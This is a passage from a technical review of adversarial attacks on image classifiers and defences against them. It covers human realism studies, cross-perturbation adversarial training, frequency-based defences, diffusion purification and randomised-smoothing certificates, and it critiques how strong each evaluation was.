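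They computed LPIPS with AlexNet, an older network, so the network under attack wasn't also used to measure how visible the changes were. This doesn't make AlexNet a reliable substitute for human viewers.

### Asking people with SCOOTER

Xiao and colleagues had people judge the images from their displacement attack, stAdv. According to Zhang and colleagues, people found these images harder to tell from real ones than images from two additive attacks were. *SCOOTER* gives a more formal test for unrestricted attacks and applies it to six of them, with 346 participants.

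It starts from a clean image that has one correct label, which the model gets right. An altered version is an unrestricted adversarial example if the change isn't defined by a norm limit on the pixels and three conditions hold:

- The label that people most often choose is the same as for the clean image.
- The model gives a different label.
- People's average rating of how real the altered image looks is within a set tolerance of their average rating for clean images from the same source.

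A limit on a latent code is allowed. The third condition compares each altered image with its source because many ImageNet photographs are already blurry or badly lit.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online service, and required fluent English and normal colour vision. The median age was 29. The study had three stages:

1. Participants identified digits in five colour-vision tests. One mistake disqualified them.
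2. They picked out the modified picture in six pairs and had to get at least five right.
3. They rated 50 clean pictures and 50 pictures from a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six attention checks were mixed in, and failing two meant exclusion.

A study that finds no significant difference between clean and attacked pictures may have had too few participants. *SCOOTER* therefore uses an equivalence test. The test assumes that the average ratings of clean and attacked pictures differ by more than 0.2, and an attack passes only if the data rule this out. The 0.2 limit comes from the first three experiments, where the researchers repeatedly drew random groups of 50 participants. The groups' average ratings of clean pictures differed from the overall average by up to about 0.2.

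All six attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist L∞ noise of up to 4/255, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. The hue and saturation shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool change colours, while DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP use diffusion models. AdvPP draws images from a diffusion model, favouring those that fool the classifier and keep the content of the original.

| Attack | Success rate | Rating, attacked | Rating, clean | Difference |
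|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Every attack failed the test, and even the smallest difference, for AdvPP, was more than five times the tolerance. In the AdvPP and ACA studies, participants also rated clean pictures lower and took longer to decide, which suggests that these attacks made them less sure what a real photograph looked like.

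The hue and saturation shift, the simplest attack, had a higher average realism rating than four of the other five. But each attack's ratings cover only the photographs it succeeded on, which number about 240 for AdvPP and more than 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. AdvPP may have succeeded mainly on photographs that needed little change, so its better rating doesn't mean it would look better on the same photographs.

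The trained network probably made the attacks more visible. In the Latent Transfer Attack study, where the attack was computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 instead, viewers judged 57% of DiffAttack's images to be unmodified. *SCOOTER* participants also knew they were looking for modified pictures, and half the pictures they rated were modified, so the test is stricter than casual viewing. *SCOOTER* included no noise attack, so it can't show whether unrestricted changes are more visible than noise.

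The raters also weren't asked what each picture showed, so the task tested the third condition of the definition but not the first. This matters most for ACA, whose images only vaguely resembled the originals.

### Automated measures against human ratings

The researchers also combined eight automated measures of image quality into one score. Natural Color Fool ranked first, although people rated its images as the least real, and ACA ranked last, although people rated its images above those of three other attacks. Sample size may explain part of this mismatch, because one of the measures, Fréchet distance, tends to be higher for small sets of images, and it was highest for the two attacks with the fewest successful images.

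Measures that compare each attacked image with its original avoid that problem, but none of the 15 that the researchers tested was reliable. The best, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings, and its correlation was close to zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, was a better first check for some attacks. It negatively rated 89% to 95% of the images from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. Rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o would cost about $5, compared with £215 for a study with people. Newer models may do better.

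### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between kinds of attack should meet these conditions:

- People notice the changes equally often.
- Other people, who haven't seen the clean images, still give the attacked images their original labels.
- The attacks run on the same models and the same clean images, and failures count in the results.
- Each attack has the same amount of computation, and enough of it to get close to its best result.

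Comparing two attacks at equal visibility can reverse their ranking. Suppose a colour attack fools a model on 90% of images and people notice the change in 85% of them, while a noise attack fools it on 60% and people notice the change in 60%. Suppose also that tightening the colour attack's limit until people notice only 60% of its changes lowers its success rate to 40%. The noise attack is then the stronger one at equal visibility.

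Laidlaw and Feizi's comparison of colour, noise and displacement meets some of these conditions. All the attacks ran on the same CIFAR-10 networks. The main experiments used a fixed limit for each kind of change, but the LPIPS experiment varied the limits for colour and noise, which allows a comparison at equal LPIPS. The paper has no comparable test of whether people notice the changes or would still give the images the same labels.

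Every attack ran for 300 rounds, but some probably needed more. On a network trained against colour changes and noise together, noise alone reduced accuracy to 21.4% after 100 rounds and 7.5% after 300. On the same network, displacement alone reduced accuracy to 2.7% after 300 rounds, displacement with noise to 4.1%, and all three changes together to 4.6%. The combined attacks could have matched displacement alone by leaving the colours unchanged and adding no noise, so they must have missed some images within the limits that would have fooled the network.

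## Whether defences against noise stop other changes

Adversarial training prepares a network for the attacks in its training data. A network trained only on noise of up to 8/255 gets no examples with displaced edges or changed colours, so any resistance to those changes is a side effect of training on noise.

### Training on one change and testing on another

Laidlaw and Feizi measured this side effect on CIFAR-10 with three attacks: ReColorAdv, noise with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the displacement attack stAdv. For each combination of attacks, they took a ResNet-32 that already classified clean pictures well and trained it for 50 more passes through the training data, attacking half of each batch. A combined attack applied its changes to the same picture in sequence and optimised them together.

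They also tested a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs for a clean picture and its noisy version. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Trained against | Clean | Colour | Noise | Displacement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Colour | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
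| Noise | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| Displacement | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Colour and noise | 88.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Colour and displacement | 89.5 | 23.0 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 0.4 |
| Displacement and noise | 82.1 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 21.9 | 4.1 |
| All three | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Noise, with TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 5.7 |

Noise was the most useful single attack to train on. It raised accuracy under displacement from 0.9% to 16.0%. Under colour changes it raised accuracy from 3.0% to 50.6%, more than training on colour changes did. Training on the other attacks gave little protection against noise. Accuracy under noise was 5.7% for the network trained on colour changes and 0.5% for the one trained on displacement. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that colour and noise have more in common with each other than with displacement because both change pixels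 without moving them.

The TRADES network did best against each attack, and against all three together, although it was trained only against noise. It was also a WideResNet, larger than the other networks, so the training method may not explain all of its advantage. Its scores of 59.2% under colour changes and 53.6% under noise don't show which attack it resisted better, because the limits of the two attacks weren't matched for strength or visibility.

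When the attacker used all three changes at once, the TRADES network's accuracy fell to 5.7%. Part of this drop comes from a larger total change, since the combined attack may use the full limit for each type of change. Displacement and noise together already reduced accuracy to 8.6%, and colour and noise to 22.0%.

Training on a mixture of changes sometimes helped. The network trained on both displacement and noise resisted noise better than the one trained on noise alone. But every mixture that included colour did badly, and the network trained on displacement, noise and colour was worse against each change on its own than the network trained only on noise.

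A weak attack during training may explain much of this. Laidlaw and Feizi ran the attack for 100 rounds of optimisation in training and 300 in testing, and the extra rounds made the noise attack much more effective against the network trained on colour and noise. Training had apparently slowed the attack more than it had made the network resistant to it.

Removing the colour from pictures doesn't stop a colour attack. An undefended network that converted its input to greyscale was 4.1% accurate under ReColorAdv, about the same as an undefended network given colour images, because the attack can still change brightness. The conversion also lowered clean accuracy by about four percentage points.

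### Why resisting two changes can conflict

In the same year, Kang, Sun and colleagues reported in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* that training against one kind of change doesn't always help against another and can make a network more vulnerable to it. Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, also from that year, proved that a trade-off between robustness to different kinds of change is unavoidable in a simple statistical model where one feature is strongly related to the label and many others are weakly related.

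A small example shows how such a conflict arises. Suppose a picture of class A has one strong value of +1 and a hundred weak values of +0.1, and a picture of class B has the same values with minus signs. A linear classifier multiplies the strong value by a weight a and each weak value by a weight b, adds the results, and labels the picture A if the sum is positive.

L∞ noise of 0.2 turns every weak value of a class A picture from +0.1 to −0.1, but lowers the strong value only to 0.8. The answer stays correct if 0.8a − 10b is positive, so a must be more than 12.5 times b. L1 noise of 2 can turn the strong value from +1 to −1. The answer then stays correct only if 10b − a is positive, so a must be less than 10 times b. No pair of positive weights meets both conditions, although each is easy to meet alone.

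*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) derives a similar conflict between noise and colour. In a linear approximation, L2 noise raises the loss in proportion to the length of the gradient g. A colour change can use only the part of g that lies along the directions in which colours can move, so a network that ignores colour changes needs that part to be zero. The whole of g can't be zero, because the network has to respond to something in the picture. Xie and colleagues therefore assume that the loss must change at some minimum rate along a direction that matters for the task.

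In a two-pixel example, the colour change moves both pixels by the same amount, and the task requires a gradient (g₁, g₂) with 3g₁ + g₂ of at least 1. The shortest such gradient, (0.3, 0.1), has a length of 0.32. It is the best against noise but leaves some sensitivity to the colour change. Removing that sensitivity requires g₁ + g₂ = 0, and the shortest gradient that also meets the task requirement is (0.5, −0.5), with a length of 0.71. Complete resistance to the colour change therefore makes noise 2.2 times as effective.

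The theorem is compatible with the large benefit that noise training brought against ReColorAdv. The part of the gradient along the colour directions can't be longer than the whole gradient, so shortening the gradient also limits colour attacks. The trade-off appears only once the network has no excess sensitivity left to remove. The theorem covers only very small changes and complete insensitivity to colour, so it can't predict how large the trade-off will be in a real network.

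### Separate filters for different attacks

TaFD, the defence that Xie and colleagues built on this argument, avoids asking one set of filters to resist everything. It relies on differences in frequency: noise attacks put more of their energy into high frequencies, while a colour filter such as ACE changes mostly low ones. The defence works as follows:

1. It measures how much of the picture's energy lies in low, middle and high frequencies, with separate measurements for brightness and colour.
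2. During training, it averages these measurements for each type of attack and sorts the attacks into six groups with similar averages.
3. A small network learns to recognise the group from the picture.
4. At several layers, the main network divides its signal by frequency and uses the filters reserved for that group.

The main test used seven attacks: L∞ noise, L2 noise and five attacks on colour or lightness. With six groups for seven attacks, most attacks did not share filters. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

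| Training method | Clean | L∞ noise | ACE colour curves | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss over all attacks | 73.5 | 7.3 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| RAMP | 51.3 | 25.5 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| MNG | 71.7 | 4.7 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| TaFD | 76.9 | 13.6 | 37.4 | 31.9 |

RAMP, designed to balance several noise norms, matched a network trained on L∞ noise alone but lost almost all its accuracy under colour curves. MNG, which adds learned noise during training, showed the opposite pattern. TaFD was more balanced but kept only about half of RAMP's accuracy under L∞ noise. Its lead in the last column depends on the choice of attacks, because five of the seven change colour or lightness.

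A second test added stAdv and GPGD, an attack that stays close to the set of natural images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34, TaFD averaged 53.6% over five attacks, compared with 47.9% for averaging the losses. The gain under displacement was only half a point, from 40.6% to 41.1%. But on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, TaFD with a ResNet-34 averaged 12.2% in the seven-attack test, below MNG's 14.1%.

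Frequency accounts for less of the improvement than the method's name suggests. On CIFAR-100, a version with a single group averaged 26.0%. Using separate filters without dividing by frequency raised this to 29.4%, and dividing by frequency added the remaining 2.5 points.

TaFD trained on every type of attack used in these tests, so the results don't show how well it would resist a new type. Results for PUAT, a competing method, suggest that resisting unfamiliar attacks is hard. PUAT trains on unrestricted images from a generative model instead of on particular attacks, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 25.5% under L∞ noise but only 1.2% under ACE.

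In testing, the colour and displacement attacks also ran for 10 steps, as they had in training, while the noise attacks ran for 100. Longer attacks might lower TaFD's figures, since Laidlaw and Feizi's networks lost a lot of accuracy between 100 and 300 rounds.

An attacker could also try to make the small network choose the wrong filters. Xie and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the attack's loss that rewards a wrong choice of group. For L∞ noise and ReColorAdv, the small network then chose wrongly almost every time, yet TaFD's accuracy did not fall. They explain that the extra term pulls the attack away from the changes that would best fool the classifier. The attack is therefore a poor test of the worst case. A stronger attack might aim for each of the six groups in turn and keep whichever picture fooled the classifier.

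### What purification takes for granted

Purification cleans the picture before it reaches the classifier, which stays unchanged. DiffPure adds random noise to drown out the attacker's pattern, then removes all the noise with a diffusion model. LM instead adjusts the picture step by step to make it more likely under the diffusion model.

Both methods work well when the clean image is the nearest natural picture to the attacked one. This is reasonable to assume for small noise but not for blur or displacement. As with the row of pixels whose edge moved by one position, the attacked image can differ so much from the clean one that natural pictures of other classes are just as close to it. Purification may then leave the blur in place or turn the image into a picture of something else.

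Nan and colleagues show where LM's objective assumes additive noise. Suppose the defender looks for the most probable pair of clean image x and change θ that together produce the attacked image x'. If the change is added noise of any size, every possible x can produce x' exactly, with θ = x' − x. The attacked image therefore rules out no clean image, and the defender only has to find a likely x, which is LM's objective. If the change is a blur, only some clean images could have produced x', and LM doesn't use that information.

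### Recovering the picture and the change together

NAPPure, the defence that Nan and colleagues propose, keeps this information by searching for x and θ at the same time. It minimises

‖D(x + n) − x‖² + λ₁·φ(θ) + λ₂·‖x' − T(x, θ)‖²,

where n is random noise and D is the diffusion model's denoiser. The first term is small for a natural picture, because the denoiser can restore it after noise has been added. The function φ measures how far θ is from the identity parameter θ0, so the second term discourages large changes. The third term requires the recovered picture, once changed by θ, to match the picture that the defender received.

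A blur with weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 turns the sharp edge (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) into (0.1, 0.18, 0.82, 0.9). For blurred traffic signs, Nan and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.001 and λ₂ to 3. If the defence recovers both the sharp edge and the right kernel, the third term is zero and the second is 0.001 × 0.06, or 0.00006. If it recovers the sharp edge but uses a kernel that does no blurring, the second term is zero and the third is 3 × 0.0128, or about 0.038. Sharpening the edge therefore adds very little to these terms when the defence can model the softness as blur.

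The search starts from the received picture and the identity parameter, then alternates gradient steps on x and θ, usually for 500 rounds. A patch's position and size have no useful gradient, so NAPPure uses a small network that approximates the pasting. If the change is noise and φ places no limit on it, the method reduces to LM.

The main test used GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The displacement attack could move pixels by up to 1.2 positions before smoothing, and the noise budget was 24/255. The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent.

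| Defence | Blur | Patch | Displacement | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial training on the same change | 61.7 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 47.9 |
| DiffPure | 61.5 | 46.3 | 21.9 | 60.7 |
| LM | 53.3 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 79.1 |
| NAPPure, type of change known | 86.9 | 74.2 | 51.4 | 83.2 |
| NAPPure, type unknown | 76.2 | 57.2 | 37.4 | 66.4 |

LM defended well against noise, but it did not help against patches and slightly lowered accuracy under blur. DiffPure transferred better, perhaps because the noise it adds partly destroys any fine pattern, including one inside a patch. NAPPure had its largest advantage over DiffPure under displacement, at 29 percentage points, and also did well against ordinary noise.

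The last row is the fairer comparison with DiffPure and LM, which use the same procedure for every attack. In that version, NAPPure applies all four kinds of change in sequence and learns how much of each to use. It still beat DiffPure by 6 to 16 points. It also did best when Nan and colleagues combined weaker versions of all four changes in one attack, with 54.5% accuracy against 30.0% for DiffPure.

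### The limits of the NAPPure tests

Each test used only 512 images, so chance alone can move an accuracy near 50% by about four points in either direction. The gap between NAPPure and DiffPure under displacement is far too large to be due to chance, but NAPPure's four-point lead over LM under noise is less certain.

The traffic signs also suit NAPPure because their meaning depends on clear outlines, which blur and displacement damage and NAPPure restores well. On CIFAR-10, NAPPure led DiffPure by 7 points for blur and patches and by 25 for displacement, but adversarial training on patches matched NAPPure against patches. On 512 ImageNet pictures, NAPPure was 21.5% accurate under blur, compared with 20.8% for DiffPure. Under displacement, it was also 21.5% accurate, compared with 7.8% for DiffPure and 18.0% for LM.

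The best results require the defender to know what kind of change the attacker made, though its exact size matters less. When the patch grew from 7 by 7 pixels to 9 by 9, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.0%. Nan and colleagues also chose λ₁ and λ₂ separately for each kind of attack by testing many pairs of values on other attacked pictures, which a defender facing an unfamiliar attack couldn't do.

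The largest doubt is whether the attack was strong enough. Nan and colleagues say they attacked each defence with white-box APGD, using cross-entropy loss. Attacking NAPPure this way requires passing the gradient back through hundreds of rounds of optimisation, each with fresh random noise. They don't explain how they did this or whether they averaged over the noise. Loops and randomness can both make gradients misleading, so AutoAttack's other losses, or BPDA with averaging, might lower the accuracy of NAPPure and the other purifiers.

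Running the search for too long can also lower accuracy. On traffic signs with patches, accuracy rose from 63.5% after 100 rounds of purification to 74.2% after 500, then fell to 60.7% after 1,000. Nan and colleagues think the defence had begun to overfit θ.

### Filtering out high frequencies

Some defences assume that an attack lives in the fine detail of a picture. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, describe one for CLIP, a model that labels a picture by comparing its embedding, a list of numbers, with the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a dog". Their defence, CSR, works in three steps:

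1. Filter out the picture's middle and high frequencies, and compare the embeddings of the original and filtered pictures.
2. If the cosine of the angle between the embeddings is at least 0.85, pass the original picture on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, compute noise of up to 4/255 that moves the picture's embedding toward that of the filtered picture and away from its own starting point.

The check works because filtering hardly changes the embedding of a clean picture but greatly changes the embedding of one with computed noise. On ImageNet, projected gradient descent with a budget of 1/255 reduced plain CLIP's accuracy from 63.9% to zero. CSR had 62.5% accuracy on clean pictures and 58.9% on attacked ones. It took about 4 milliseconds for a clean picture and 26 for an attacked one, which is much faster than a long diffusion process.

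Some of the reported accuracies are too high to be worst-case figures. On a set of aircraft photographs, the defended model was 22.7% accurate on clean pictures and 31.2% accurate on attacked ones. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than accuracy on clean pictures. The attack must therefore have ignored the defence or failed to find useful gradients through it. CSR may benefit from such an attack, because moving away from the attacked embedding reverses the attacker's movement away from the correct label.

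The assumption about frequency is a larger problem for other kinds of change. Suppose the filter replaces each pixel's value with half of that value plus a quarter of each of its two neighbours' values. The filter removes noise that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, since 0.05 − 0.025 − 0.025 is zero, but it doesn't alter a change of +0.1 to every pixel.

Nie and colleagues argue that attackers have little reason to use low frequencies. In their tests, low-frequency noise needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency noise of 2/255, and it left visible waves. But a colour attack has a different limit from a noise budget, and it can shift a whole region by far more than 2/255 without leaving waves. The original and filtered pictures would then have the same wrong colours, so their embeddings could stay close enough for CSR to miss the attack. Even if CSR detected the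 attack, it would pull the picture toward a filtered copy that contains the same colour changes.

### A guarantee against L2 noise

The defences so far are supported only by test results, and a better attack could lower any of those figures. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the classifier's answer.

Randomised smoothing gives such a proof for L2 noise. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p, the probability of the most common label, is above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

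σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ gives the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, it is 1.28 and the guaranteed radius is 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of labels, in which a flat boundary separates the noisy copies with the correct label from the rest. If 90% of the copies are on the correct side, the picture is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.32, from the boundary. Moving the picture straight towards the boundary by 0.32 puts it on the boundary, where only half of its noisy copies get the correct label. For any other arrangement with the same p, the attacker must move the picture at least as far.

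The defender has to estimate p from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.62. The proof guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the smoothed classifier mislabels the clean picture, it keeps the wrong label.

The guarantee covers every image within the radius, however it was produced, including one made by a tiny displacement or colour change. Most changes that interest attackers are much larger in L2. In a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 values by 1, an L2 distance of 9.8. Darkening a uniform mid-grey picture of the same size by 10% gives a distance of 2.8. Both distances are far outside a radius of 0.32, so the certificate does not cover either change.

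### Guarantees against brightness, blur and rotation

The same idea can protect against a transformation if the defender randomises the transformation's parameter instead of the pixels. For brightness, the defender multiplies each copy of the picture by a random factor c, with log c drawn from a normal distribution. Suppose the standard deviation of log c is 0.1 and 90% of the copies get the same label. The formula then guarantees that the answer stays the same for any change in log c of up to 0.128, or a brightness factor between 0.88 and 1.14. This includes the 10% darkening that the L2 certificate couldn't cover.

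The proof works because two brightness changes combine into one. If the attacker multiplies the picture by 0.9 and the defender multiplies it by 1.05, the result is the original multiplied by 0.945. The attack only moves the centre of the defender's random distribution, just as added noise does in the pixel version. The guarantee holds only while no values are clipped. For example, a pixel of 0.9 multiplied by 1.2 becomes 1.08, and if the software clips it to 1, no later factor can restore both that pixel and its darker neighbours.

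Gaussian blur combines in a similar way, because blurring twice adds the squares of the two widths. Blur can't be negative, so the defender draws the squared width from a one-sided distribution, such as the exponential. If its average is m, the answer is guaranteed for any added squared width below

m·ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

With m = 1 and p = 0.9, the limit is 1.61, which corresponds to a blur about 1.27 pixels wide. The calculation ignores small errors at the picture's borders and in the pixel grid. More importantly, it applies only to Gaussian blur, not to the attack of Nan and colleagues, which chooses all 25 weights of a kernel.

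Rotation is harder because rotating a picture by 10° and then by 20° doesn't give exactly the same pixels as rotating it by 30°. Each rotation averages neighbouring pixels and can push corners out of view. One solution is to test many angles and use the L2 certificate to cover the angles in between.

Suppose a picture provably changes by at most 1 in L2 distance for each degree of rotation. With tests every 0.2°, the picture at any angle in the range is within an L2 distance of 0.1 of a tested picture. If the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every tested angle, each time with a radius of 0.32, that answer is guaranteed for all the angles in between. Covering 30° in both directions takes 301 tests, or about 300,000 classifications if each test uses 1,000 noisy copies. Each test also needs a stricter confidence level to keep the combined guarantee reliable.

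This method also gives some protection against a mixture of changes. Since the gaps between angles use up only 0.1 of each radius, the attacker could rotate the picture by any angle in the range and add L2 noise of up to 0.22 without changing the answer. A free flow field is much harder to cover, because it has 2,048 numbers for a picture of this size, too many for any practical grid. Xie and colleagues leave certificates for TaFD, which faces noise, colour and displacement together, to future work.
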